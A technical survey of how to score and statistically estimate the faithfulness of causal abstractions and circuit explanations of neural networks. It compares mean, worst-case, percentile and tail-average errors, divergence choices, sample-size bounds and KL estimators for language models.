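An evaluator who tests an explanation under a thousand interventions gets a thousand errors and usually wants to summarize them in one number. Rischel and Weichwald report the largest error, as do Zennaro and colleagues, who want a robust, worst-case figure. Kekić and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues report the mean. Méloux and colleagues also report the mean, which they prefer because it is easier to estimate from a sample. The mean and the maximum can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and both depend on which interventions the evaluator includes.

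### A rare failure or a constant small error

Suppose one explanation is completely wrong on 1% of interventions, with a total variation of 1, and exactly right on the rest. Another is off by 0.05 on every intervention. The first has the lower mean error (0.01 versus 0.05), but the second has the lower maximum error (0.05 versus 1).

Whether the average or the worst case suits a user better depends on how interventions will arise in use. If they occur at random, with the same frequencies as in the test, the mean is the average error the user should expect. It also limits how common large errors can be, because the share of interventions with an error of at least t cannot exceed the mean divided by t. For example, a mean of 0.01 allows errors of 0.1 or more on at most 10% of interventions.

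The mean is much less useful if someone uses the explanation to choose the intervention, because picking the one with the highest predicted reward favors those whose reward the explanation overestimates most. Suppose a user can choose among 100 interventions. The explanation correctly predicts an expected reward of 0.5 for 99 of them. It predicts 1 for the last, but its true expected reward is 0. The average error in expected reward is only 0.01, but the user will pick the last intervention and get 0.5 less on average than any other choice would give.

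Zennaro and colleagues therefore use a maximum in their work on decision-making. They compare reward distributions using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of an average squared distance. Their first quantity, e, is the largest distance, over all relevant actions, between the explanation's reward distribution and the translated low-level one. Their second, s, is the largest distance that translation itself moves any action's reward distribution. The means of two distributions never differ by more than their 2-Wasserstein distance, so the explanation's expected reward for every action is within e + s of the true one. As with total variation, a user who picks the action with the highest predicted reward therefore loses at most 2(e + s) in expected reward.

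The second quantity is necessary because e can be zero even for a very bad translation. Zennaro and colleagues give an example with two treatments and two outcomes, in which the translation swaps the treatment labels and the outcome labels. If the system is symmetric, the explanation's predictions match the translated results exactly, but the best treatment in one model corresponds to the worst in the other.

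### Percentiles and tail averages

An evaluator can also choose a rule between the mean and the maximum. A percentile is the error that a given share of interventions does not exceed. A tail average is the mean error over the worst interventions, such as the worst 5%.

| Rule | Completely wrong on 1% | Off by 0.05 on all |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 95th percentile | 0 | 0.05 |
| 99.5th percentile | 1 | 0.05 |
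| Average of the worst 20% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.05 |

The percentile jumps from 0 to 1 at the 99th, so lower percentiles don't reflect the failure at all. The tail average changes gradually, from the mean when the tail includes every intervention towards the maximum as the tail shrinks. Here the two explanations tie at a tail of 20%, and the one with the constant error scores better at any smaller tail.

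Tail averages also show how high the mean error could be if interventions occur at different frequencies in use than in the test. If no intervention becomes more than 20 times as common, the mean error can be at most the average over the worst 5%. It reaches that maximum when only the worst 5% are used. An evaluator who expects no intervention to become more than k times as common can therefore average over the worst 1/k of interventions.

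Another weakness of percentiles is that a chain of explanations can score worse than the sum of its steps' scores. Suppose two successive simplifications each introduce the maximum error of 1 on a different 1% of interventions and no error elsewhere. The 99th percentile error is 0 for each step but 1 for the whole chain, which is wrong on 2% of interventions. Tail averages of total variation avoid this problem if all the scores use matching interventions. On the interventions where the chain does worst, its average error is at most the sum of the two steps' average errors, and each step's average there is at most its own tail average.

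### Which interventions count?

The maximum ignores how often each intervention occurs, but it still depends on which interventions the evaluator allows. One of Méloux and colleagues' controlled tests shows how much this can matter. An internal variable M can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, but ordinary inputs produce only 0 and 2. Under the correct explanation, the output is on when M is at least 2, and under a rival explanation, it is on when M is at least 1. The two differ only at M = 1.

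If the evaluator sets M only to values that real inputs produce, the rival's mean and maximum errors are both 0. If the evaluator sets M to each of the four values equally often, the rival's mean error is 0.25 and its maximum is 1. The rival fully describes what the system does on ordinary inputs, so this error doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know about those, but it would mislead someone who planned to edit M directly.

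For a fixed explanation, adding interventions can never lower the maximum, but a broader set is not always more cautious when the score is used to select an explanation or a translation. An experiment by Zennaro and colleagues illustrates this with two models of lung cancer. The detailed model has 12 variables, including anxiety, peer pressure, genetics and allergy. The simple model has an environment variable with three values, a genetic variable with two, and lung cancer as the outcome. Anxiety and peer pressure together translate to the environment variable, and genetics and allergy to the genetic variable, but how their values translate is left open.

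For each of three sets of interventions, Zennaro and colleagues tried all 1,008 possible translations and kept the one with the smallest worst-case Jensen-Shannon distance. The broad set covered setting the environment, setting the genetic variable, and setting both. The second set covered only setting both, and the third only setting the environment. They then tested how well each selected translation predicted the effect of the environment on lung cancer.

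| | Smallest worst-case error | Environment 0 | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model's prediction | | 0.445 | 0.555 | 0.655 |
| Selected on the broad set | 0.254 | 0.194 | 0.271 | 0.438 |
| Selected on both causes together | 0.221 | 0.563 | 0.730 | 0.807 |
| Selected on the environment only | 0.129 | 0.557 | 0.730 | 0.806 |

The last three columns give the probability of lung cancer, and the lower rows come from the detailed model after translation. With two outcomes, total variation is the difference between the probabilities. The translation selected on the broad set is off by 0.251 on average and 0.284 at worst, while the one selected on the environment alone is off by 0.146 on average and 0.175 at worst.

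The translation selected with the broad set also swaps the outcome's labels. It translates lung cancer in the detailed model as no lung cancer in the simple one, so its figure of 0.194 is the detailed model's probability of staying free of cancer. It also reverses the order of the environment's values. This is the same kind of double swap as in the decision-making example, and a score that compares only the translated distributions cannot penalize it.

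The targeted set did best, as expected, because it selected for the question on which the translations were then judged. The two narrower sets selected the same translation, which has an error of 0.129 for the environment and 0.221 for both causes together. Its error for the genetic variable alone must be at least 0.254, or the broad set would have selected it too. A user interested in genetics might reasonably make the opposite choice. The experiment is mainly useful for showing how much error results from including questions the user does not care about, which here was an extra 0.1 in the predicted probability of cancer. Evaluators can avoid this error by deciding which interventions to admit, based on the intended use, before they select a translation.

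### When averages add along a chain

Worst-case errors in total variation add along a chain of simplifications, as the previous section explained. Méloux and colleagues prove the same for mean errors, provided that the intervention distributions at the different levels match. They apply the single-intervention inequality to each intervention and average both sides. The distributions must match because the chain determines how often each intermediate intervention occurs, and these frequencies may differ from the ones an evaluator used to score the steps separately.

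Let p(i) be the probability of intervention i in the separate test of a step, π(i) its probability within the chain, and e(i) the step's error. Then

Σ π(i) e(i) = Σ p(i) × (π(i)/p(i)) × e(i) ≤ r × Σ p(i) e(i),

where r is the largest value of π(i)/p(i). A mismatch can therefore multiply a step's mean error by up to r. If the evaluator samples interventions on the final explanation and works downwards, the penalty falls on the first simplification:

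error of the whole chain ≤ r × error of the first step + error of the second step.

If the evaluator samples interventions on the network and translates them upwards, r multiplies the second step's error instead. If the separate test omits an intervention that occurs in the chain, r is infinite and the mean errors put no bound on the chain's error.

The error can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose a network has a dial with 100 settings and outputs 1 only at setting 100. A first explanation keeps the dial but always predicts 0, so its mean error is 0.01 when all settings are tested equally often. A second explanation reduces the dial to two values, "top" and "not top", and also always predicts 0, so it agrees perfectly with the first. But if an evaluator tests the second explanation against the network using its two values equally often, the mean error is 0.5. The top setting has become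 50 times as common, so r is 50 and the bound is also exactly 0.5.

A tail average would have revealed the problem in advance. The first explanation's average error over its worst 2% of settings is also 0.5, and its overall average error cannot exceed that value if no setting becomes more than 50 times as frequent. The maximum error does not depend on how frequent the settings are.

Méloux and colleagues also argue that the way Zennaro and colleagues' scores treat randomness prevents valid abstractions from composing. This seems to conflict with Zennaro and colleagues' proof that all four scores obey the triangle inequality. The conflict arises from how translations are reversed. Three of the scores reverse a translation by spreading probability evenly over every low-level value that translates to the given high-level value. The proof reverses a chain of two translations one step at a time,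 but spreading probability in two steps gives the same result as spreading it all at once only if the groups being merged are the same size.

Suppose a neuron has ten "on" settings and the network outputs 1 only for the tenth. The first explanation groups settings one to nine as "low", labels the tenth "high", and correctly predicts 0 for low and 1 for high. The second explanation merges low and high into "on" and predicts 1 with probability 0.5. If low and high are equally likely, this matches the first explanation, so there is zero error both between the network and the first explanation and between the first explanation and the second. But if all ten settings are equally likely, the network outputs 1 with probability 0.1. The total variation between the network and the second explanation is 0.4, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.32 with natural logarithms.

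The criticism is therefore correct for the three scores that reverse a translation, if the evaluator scores the combined translation directly. It does not apply to the fourth, the original interventional consistency error, which only translates upwards. Rischel and Weichwald avoid the problem by making the choice of low-level interventions part of the abstraction, so combining two abstractions also combines those choices.

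The averaged score of Méloux and colleagues handles this example better because it compares outputs separately for each low-level setting. The second explanation predicts 0.5, which is off by 0.5 for both low and high, so the second step no longer appears perfect. If every step has zero error, the chain does too.

But when the steps have errors, Méloux and colleagues' top-down score needs the same condition about group sizes. Suppose the network instead outputs 1 for the nine low settings and 0 for the high one, and both explanations always predict 0 when the neuron is on. If low and high are equally likely, the first step has a mean error of 0.5, and the second step has none. Over the ten settings, the chain's mean error is 0.9. They rule out such cases with an assumption, which equal group sizes are one way to satisfy.

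### Searching for the worst case

The maximum is harder to measure than the mean, because a sample may miss the worst intervention. The largest error in a sample is only a lower limit on the true maximum. For circuits in language models, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the tail directly. They took three published circuits and compared each with the full network it came from:

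- The indirect object circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other.
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes a range of years with a later year.
- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer network, predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function.

Each test isolated a circuit by running the network on one input and replacing the contributions from outside the circuit with those from a second input. Pairing each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs gave a million combinations per circuit, and the KL divergence from the network to the circuit was computed for each.

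| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Largest found | Mean KL, matched replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

Even the means in the first column are high. If the network were certain of its answer, a divergence of 5.15 nats would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of 0.6%. The worst cases also revealed patterns that a mean would not show. Many of the indirect object circuit's largest errors involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst cases used the same function as the replacement input, which often led the circuit to predict "file", one of that function's parameters.

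A large KL divergence did not always mean a wrong answer. In the greater-than circuit's ten worst cases, the circuit and the network had the same most likely answer but spread their probability differently. These cases had late starting years, such as 1694, which leave few valid completions. The replacement inputs had early starting years, which allow almost any completion.

The last column shows how strongly the results depend on which interventions are admitted. The original circuit studies used more closely matched replacements. In the indirect object study, the replacement sentence kept the same place and object and changed only the names. With matched replacements, the indirect object circuit's mean error falls by a factor of almost nine, and the greater-than circuit's by a factor of 26. The indirect object circuit's mean error also goes from above the docstring circuit's to below it.

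Matching the replacements removed most of the typical error but reduced the largest errors much less, leaving some severe failures. The published means and standard deviations give a maximum with matched replacements of about 8.8 for the indirect object circuit and 10.7 for the docstring circuit.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the broader test by pointing out that the published explanation of the indirect object circuit does not depend on the place or the object. That is a good reason to vary them, because a test that holds a feature fixed cannot check the claim that the feature is irrelevant.

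### Proving a limit on the worst case

Sampling can find bad cases but cannot rule them out. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) rules them out for circuits in vision networks, using software that proves properties of neural networks. The paper defines two guarantees, each of which limits the difference between the circuit's output scores and the network's to a tolerance δ.

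The first guarantee covers changes to the input. Everything outside the circuit stays fixed at chosen values, and the circuit must remain within δ of the network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given image. The second covers changes to the values outside the circuit. The input stays fixed, and the circuit must remain within δ of the network's output for every set of outside values that the network can produce from inputs in the region. The second guarantee is the worst-case form of the test that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran by sampling, although the region usually covers much less than a whole task.

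To prove the first guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then looks for any input in the region that makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. For the second guarantee, the network and the circuit get separate inputs, and the parts outside the circuit take their values from the network's run. The verifier often calculates bounds on the outputs instead of exact values, so it may fail to certify a circuit that satisfies the guarantee. In their experiments, tiny changes could break the agreement between the network and circuits found by sampling, while their method produced circuits with certified agreement.

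These guarantees limit output scores before the softmax, but they also imply limits on divergences. If no label's score differs by more than δ, each exponentiated score changes by a factor between e^(−δ) and e^δ. The odds of any event can therefore change by a factor of at most e^(2δ). The largest possible change in its probability occurs when the odds go from e^(−δ) to e^δ, which gives

TV ≤ (e^δ − 1)/(e^δ + 1) ≤ δ/2.

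A certified tolerance of 0.1 keeps total variation below 0.05 for every input or replacement in the region. A finite sample cannot establish this bound without assumptions about how the network behaves between the sampled points.

### Worst case over environments

An evaluator can also average over some conditions and take the worst case over others. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* averages over interventions and takes the worst case over environments. An environment is a distribution of the background variables that a causal model leaves unexplained. For a network with fixed weights, the closest equivalent is the distribution of inputs.

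The method, DiRoCA, starts with the environments estimated from data for the low-level and high-level models. It considers every pair of environments within a chosen 2-Wasserstein distance of these estimates, called the radius, and looks for the translation T that solves

minimise over T: max over nearby environments of (mean error over interventions).

A radius of 0 includes only the estimated environments, and an unlimited radius includes all possible ones. Tail averages also protect against a change in distribution, but only by giving more weight to cases from the test. A Wasserstein ball also includes distributions over untested inputs, as long as those inputs are close to tested ones. If an evaluator compares outputs input by input, and the error changes by at most k per unit of input distance, a radius of ε can raise the mean error by at most kε. This bound follows from the dual form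 of Wasserstein distance.

The two experiments used linear causal models, with translations that reduced three variables to two and six variables to three. The table gives the mean errors, in 2-Wasserstein distance, for models with normally distributed noise. The "shifted" columns show the errors after extra noise was added to all the test data.

| Radius for each model | Three variables, clean | Three variables, shifted | Six variables, clean | Six variables, shifted |
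|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 6.74 | 5.45 | 64.73 |
| 0.11 | 2.67 | 11.28 | 5.86 | 61.86 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 2.37 | 5.53 | 25.79 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 2.59 | 6.81 | 22.99 |

Robustness with a radius of 2 raises the error only slightly on clean data and greatly reduces it on shifted data. The gains were smaller when the method worked directly from samples, without assuming normal distributions. On shifted data, a radius of 2 lowered the error by 9% in the three-variable problem and 15% in the six-variable one.

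The results for a radius of 0.11 are harder to explain. The paper recommends this value on theoretical grounds, as large enough to include the true environment with high probability. It is so close to 0 that the two rows of results should be similar, but in the three-variable problem it roughly doubles the error on clean data and also does worse on shifted data. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from how the algorithm searches for a translation rather than from the radius. The tests also use average errors under added normal, Student-t or exponential noise, so they measure how well the translations tolerate random noise, not the worst case that the method is designed to limit.

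## How many interventions does a reliable score need?

A score computed from a sample of interventions only estimates the score over all of them. The simplest method needs about 18,400 trials to estimate a mean error to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If the evaluator only wants to show that an explanation fails on fewer than 1% of interventions, about 300 trials without a failure are enough.

### Bounding a mean

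Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, starts by fixing the claim. The evaluator states a distribution over inputs and a distribution over interventions, draws from both on each trial, and computes a score between 0 and 1. The target is the mean score over the stated distributions. Hoeffding's inequality says that after n trials, the sample average is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of that mean with probability at least 1 − δ. A margin of ε therefore requires

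n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.01 requires about 18,400 trials and a margin of 0.05 requires about 740. An evaluator who tests 100 explanations and reports the best one should divide δ by 100, which multiplies the required number of trials by about 2.2.

The formula holds only if the evaluator fixes n in advance. Checking every hundred trials and stopping at the first favourable result makes a misleading score more likely. A confidence sequence solves this by providing an interval after every trial, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true mean. In Asiaee's simplest version, the interval after trial n has an error probability of at most 6δ/(π²n²), and these limits add up to δ. The intervals are wider as a result. After 5,000 trials the margin is 0.046 instead of 0.019, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 139,000 trials.

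### Fewer trials when scores vary little

Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that vary as much as their range permits, but a good explanation gets nearly the same score on every trial. Asiaee's second version takes advantage of this with an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against a candidate value m for the mean. After a score B, the gambler's money is multiplied by

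1 + λ(B − m),

where λ is a stake between −½ and ½, chosen from earlier scores. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The evaluator rejects every m against which it has reached 20 and keeps the rest as the interval.

Suppose the score is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and the explanation never disagrees with the network. Betting the full stake against m = 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.05 each trial, so the total passes 20 after 62 trials. Asiaee's gambler starts with smaller stakes and needs 64 trials to certify at least 90% agreement, while the Hoeffding sequence needs 889.

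Asiaee tested both versions on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The simplified networks kept only some of the 512 units in one layer, either by deleting the units that varied least or by merging units. Each trial made an interchange intervention on some of the remaining units in both the full and the simplified network, then compared the digits the two networks predicted.

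| Simplified network | Agreement, 10% swapped | Trials to certify 90%, betting | Trials to certify 90%, Hoeffding | Agreement, 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 units, deletion | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 | 0.689 |
| 256 units, merging | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 | 0.559 |
| 128 units, deletion | 0.917 | 4,725 | over 10,000 | 0.493 |
| 128 units, merging | 0.956 | 131 | 3,393 | 0.483 |

Betting usually needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials. The number of trials needed rises steeply when the true agreement is close to the threshold, as it is for deletion with 128 units.

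The intervention distribution matters more than the statistical method. When each unit has a 50% chance of being swapped, none of these networks comes near 90% agreement, and more trials would not help. The distribution also affects how the methods compare. With 128 units, merging is clearly better under mild swaps, but under severe swaps the two methods differ by only 0.01, well within the margin of 0.046.

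Asiaee also tested sets of attention heads, the components that move information between words, on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Each trial ran the network on a corrupted prompt, restored the chosen heads' values from the clean prompt, and measured how much of the preference for the right name returned. A set of 13 heads recovered 97.2% on average, and betting certified an average recovery of at least 95% after 357 trials. A set of three heads recovered 96.4% and needed 840 trials. These results support a narrower claim than the circuit tests of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, because the rest of the network keeps running during each trial. High recovery therefore does not show that the heads can do the task alone.

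### Looking for failures without changing the claim

Once failures appear, an evaluator may want to test more interventions like them, but a plain average would then overstate the error. Suppose an explanation fails on 1% of interventions, and the evaluator draws half the trials from the stated distribution and half from known failures. Failures then make up 50.5% of trials. To correct for this, the evaluator can multiply each score by the intervention's stated probability divided by its probability of being drawn. Each failure here gets a weight of 0.01/0.505, which brings the average back to 0.01. Drawing a fixed share of trials from the stated distribution keeps the weights bounded, so confidence sequences still work.

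In Asiaee's comparison, targeted sampling, which learned from past failures, needed more trials than random sampling. To show that one simplified network's agreement was below 70%, random sampling needed a median of 88 trials over five runs, and targeted sampling needed 118. To certify 90% agreement for a better network, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 trials, and targeted sampling needed 3,800. Reweighting is therefore mainly useful to an evaluator who wants to collect failures for study and still report a valid mean.

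### Which divergences fit these bounds?

Hoeffding's inequality and the betting method both need a score with a known range. Total variation lies between 0 and 1, as do Jensen-Shannon divergence and distance with base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the evaluator can divide the divergence by ln 2 or the distance by √(ln 2) to get the same range. Wasserstein distance also works if it has a known maximum to divide by.

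KL divergence has no upper limit, so a sample alone cannot bound its mean from above. Suppose 10,000 trials all give a KL divergence of 0. An intervention with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in them. If that intervention has a divergence of 1,000 nats and all others have 0, the true mean is 0.1 nats.

The usual solution is to clip the divergence by replacing every value above some limit c with c. The number of trials in Hoeffding's formula is then proportional to c², and a limit of 10 nats with a margin of 0.01 nats requires 1.84 million trials. Clipping also changes the mean being estimated. If an explanation has a divergence of 50 nats on one intervention in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.05 nats, but clipping at 5 nats lowers the mean to 0.005 nats.

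An evaluator can instead change the explanation so that large values cannot occur. If 1% of its predicted probability is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, its KL divergence from the network can't exceed 15.4 nats. Estimating the mean to within 0.1 nats then takes about 44,000 trials. The result is a true mean KL divergence, but for a slightly different explanation. Another option, which Asiaee mentions, is to assume that extreme values become rare quickly enough. The trials can't confirm that assumption, because it concerns values too rare to appear in them.

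### Detecting a rare error

Méloux and colleagues studied how many interventions it takes to tell a wrong explanation from a right one. They scored valid and invalid explanations repeatedly and tested whether the two sets of scores differed significantly. About 30 interventions per score were enough for most systems, though the simulated gas needed more because its results vary from run to run.

Thirty trials are too few to measure an error precisely, since Hoeffding's margin is 0.25, but they are enough to detect a wrong explanation that fails often. If an explanation fails on a share p of interventions, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Thirty trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure only if p is at least 9.5%.

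To study rarer errors, Méloux and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles simple programs into transformer weights. Their program ranks the tokens in a sequence of length ℓ by size. The wrong explanation makes a mistake only when the first token is the smallest, which has probability 1/ℓ. They calculate that detecting this mistake with 95% probability takes about 2.5ℓ interventions, and report that their experimental results for lengths from 2 to 15 closely follow a linear trend.

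The figure of 2.5ℓ is slightly too low for long sequences. Seeing the mistake at least once with 95% probability requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/ℓ).

The number of trials needed is 2.5ℓ for sequences of length 3 and 2.9ℓ for length 15, and it approaches 3ℓ as sequences get longer. With 2.5ℓ trials, the probability of seeing the mistake in a long sequence is about 92%. Their general conclusion that the number of interventions is proportional to 1/p still holds. A larger network needs more compute for each trial but does not require more trials.

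The rule of 3/p trials assumes that one failure is enough to recognise a wrong explanation. If noise in the system makes a correct explanation's scores vary too, the evaluator has to detect a shift in the mean score. That shift is proportional to p, so the number of trials needed grows as 1/p².

The same calculation shows why sampling cannot certify a maximum. If 3,000 random trials all have errors of at most 0.05, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of interventions have larger errors. This bounds roughly the 99.9th percentile of the error, but errors in the remaining 0.1% could be as large as the divergence allows.

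### When outputs are known only through samples

So far, each trial has produced an exact divergence, because a softmax lists the probability of every next token. But there are far too many possible long texts to list, so the evaluator may only be able to sample texts from the network and the explanation. If the evaluator then uses observed frequencies as probabilities, the estimated KL divergence from the network to the explanation is infinite whenever a sampled network text is missing from the explanation's sample. The estimated total variation is usually 1, its maximum, even if the network and explanation are identical, because two samples of long texts rarely have a text in common.

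*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* avoids infinite values with the Laplace estimator, which adds 1 to the count of every possible output. This works only when samples greatly outnumber outputs. With 1,000 samples and 50,000 possible tokens, at least 96% of the estimated probability goes to tokens that never appeared.

Grouping outputs into bins leaves fewer categories, but the estimate then depends on the choice of bins. Méloux and colleagues use more bins for larger samples, up to 20, and acknowledge that the quantity they estimate therefore changes with the sample size. They also smooth with a constant of 10⁻¹⁰, which, like any small floor, can dominate the KL divergence.

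For continuous outputs, nearest-neighbour estimators infer the ratio of two densities from the distances between sampled points. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) found that one such estimator was reliable on image data with 6 to 15 dimensions, but that its estimates were increasingly too low above 15.

### Estimating KL divergence between language models

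Estimation is much easier if both models can calculate the probability of a given text. The evaluator draws texts from the network and averages ln(P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the network's distribution and Q is the explanation's. This estimate is right on average, but it is noisy and can be negative. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) replaces the log ratio at each token with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. By the chain rule, the sum over tokens is still right on average, and it can't be negative.

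One experiment compared GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews. With one text per prompt, the proposed method lowered the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of texts would. Both methods gave a divergence of 6.76. A popular alternative, which adds Q(x)/P(x) − 1 to each log ratio to prevent negative values, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It becomes unstable when the network rarely produces a text to which the other model assigns a high probability.

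Amini and colleagues also claim that their estimator never has a higher variance than the plain average. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is false in general. For example, suppose the network writes "AC" or "B" with probability 1/2 each, and the explanation writes "AC", "AD" or "B" with probability 1/3 each. Every text from the network has a log ratio of ln 1.5, so the plain average is exactly right at 0.405 nats. The token-by-token method gives 0.752 for "AC" and 0.059 for "B". The explanation gives A too much probability at the first token and C too little at the second. These errors offset each other in the plain log ratio, but the token-by-token method replaces the first error with its average, so they no longer do.

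In experiments by Re and colleagues, the plain average had lower variance than the token-by-token estimate on only 1.5% of prompts. To address those cases, they combine the two estimates with a weight chosen to minimise variance. The token-by-token method helps most when the models being compared are similar, as a network and a good explanation should be. For successive versions of one model, the plain average would need 9 to 17 times as many texts to be as precise.

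Another shortcut uses one fixed set of texts for all models. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) approximates KL divergence by half the variance of the log ratio. For a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time, this gives 0.021 nats, compared with a true value of 0.020. The approximation is less accurate when an explanation assigns too little probability to a rare output. In the earlier password example, where the true probability is 1% and the predicted probability is 0.01%, it gives 0.105 nats instead of 0.036.

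Very similar distributions also cause rounding errors, because the positive and negative terms in the KL sum nearly cancel. If probabilities differ by about one part in 10,000, the true divergence is around 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats, less than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) reduces the problem by adding Q(x) − P(x) to each term. These additions sum to zero and make every term non-negative. Errors this small don't affect a pass mark of 0.01 nats, but they can change the ranking of nearly perfect explanations. Lower-precision arithmetic makes the errors larger.

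Total variation can use the same sampled texts. It equals the average, over texts from the network, of

max( 0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x) ).

Each text gives a value between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's formula applies without clipping. One text per intervention is enough, because the values are right on average. One text is not enough for Jensen-Shannon distance, because the square root of a noisy estimate is biased.

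Rare outputs need even more samples. If an output has a one-in-a-million probability, it takes about 3 million texts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) therefore samples from a second model that produces harmful outputs more often, and reweights the results. It is hard to find a second model that produces the same harmful outputs as the original.

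If the evaluator knows the exact phrase to look for, the network's probabilities can replace most of the sampling. At each position in a sampled text, Re and colleagues calculate the probability that the phrase would come next. Ordinary sampling found none of their phrases of seven or more tokens in 4 million GPT-2 texts, while their method produced an estimate for every phrase from 4,000 texts.

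## How does the choice of score change which circuit explanations pass?

Suppose a network under some intervention gives three outputs probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Explanation A predicts 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01, while explanation B predicts 0.909, 0.0909 and 0.0001. If an evaluator accepts scores up to 0.02, the choice of measure determines whether only A, only B, both or neither passes.

| Measure | A | B | Passes at 0.02 |
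|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.050 | 0.0099 | only B |
| KL divergence, network to explanation, nats | 0.0117 | 0.0362 | only A |
| KL divergence, explanation to network, nats | 0.0133 | 0.0095 | both |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, natural logarithms | 0.0556 | 0.0569 | neither |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, nats | 0.0031 | 0.0032 | both |

Explanation A moves 0.05 of the probability from the first output to the second. B moves 0.0099, all from the third output. Total variation measures the amount moved, so B scores better.

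KL divergence depends on probability ratios. A's ratios are mild, and its two terms, 0.0514 and −0.0398, mostly cancel. B makes the third output 100 times too rare, which adds 0.0461 nats, and the other two outputs offset only 0.0099 of that, so A scores better. Reversing the direction weights the same log ratio by 0.0001 instead of 0.01, so B scores better again. Underestimating an output with a probability of 1% adds at most 0.0035 nats to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A's larger but milder error adds about as much, so the two explanations nearly tie.

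Adjusting the thresholds can make some of these measures agree. Jensen-Shannon distance and KL divergence from the network both rank A first, so thresholds of 0.056 and 0.02, respectively, would accept only A. Total variation ranks B first, so no threshold on it can accept A and reject B.

The same KL divergence can also correspond to different total variation distances, even with two outputs. If the network gives each output a probability of 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats means the explanation's probabilities are off by about 0.10. If the network's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the same divergence means an error of 0.0095 when the explanation underestimates the rare output's probability, and 0.034 when it overestimates it. A single KL threshold can therefore allow ten times as much total variation on one prompt as on another.

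### What the logit difference leaves out

Many circuit studies instead use the logit difference, which is the network's pre-softmax score (logit) for the correct answer minus its logit for one chosen wrong answer. In the indirect object task, for example, the network should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and the wrong answer is "John". The softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total, so the logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities and does not measure the probability of any other word.

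Suppose a network gives the right name a probability of 0.40, the wrong name 0.10 and all other words combined 0.50, while a circuit gives them 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. Both make the right name four times as likely as the wrong one, so both logit differences are 1.39. But the total variation distance between them is 0.45, and the KL divergence from the network to the circuit is 0.83 nats.

The logit difference can also be the stricter score. If the network gives the two names probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, and the circuit swaps them but matches the network on every other token, the logit difference changes from 2.30 to −2.30. The circuit reverses the network's preference between the names, but the total variation is only 0.0009 and the KL divergence 0.002 nats, because both names are unlikely outputs.

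Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference partly because it is unaffected by attention heads that raise the logits of all names equally. Such a head does not help the network choose between the names, so they argue that it does not belong in the circuit. The contributions of different components to a logit also approximately add, whereas their effects on probability do not. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

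These are good reasons to use the logit difference to find the components that determine which of two answers gets the higher logit, but weaker reasons to use it to test whether an explanation predicts the network's output.

Published circuits show how much the choice of score matters. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, rebuilt three circuits that earlier researchers found by hand. They measured each circuit's KL divergence from the network and its original task score. For the greater-than task, the task score is the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid years.

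| Circuit | Task score | Network | Circuit | KL, nats | Mean total variation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | logit difference | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Greater-than | probability difference | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.078 | 0.20 |
| Docstring | logit difference | 0.48 | −1.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 |

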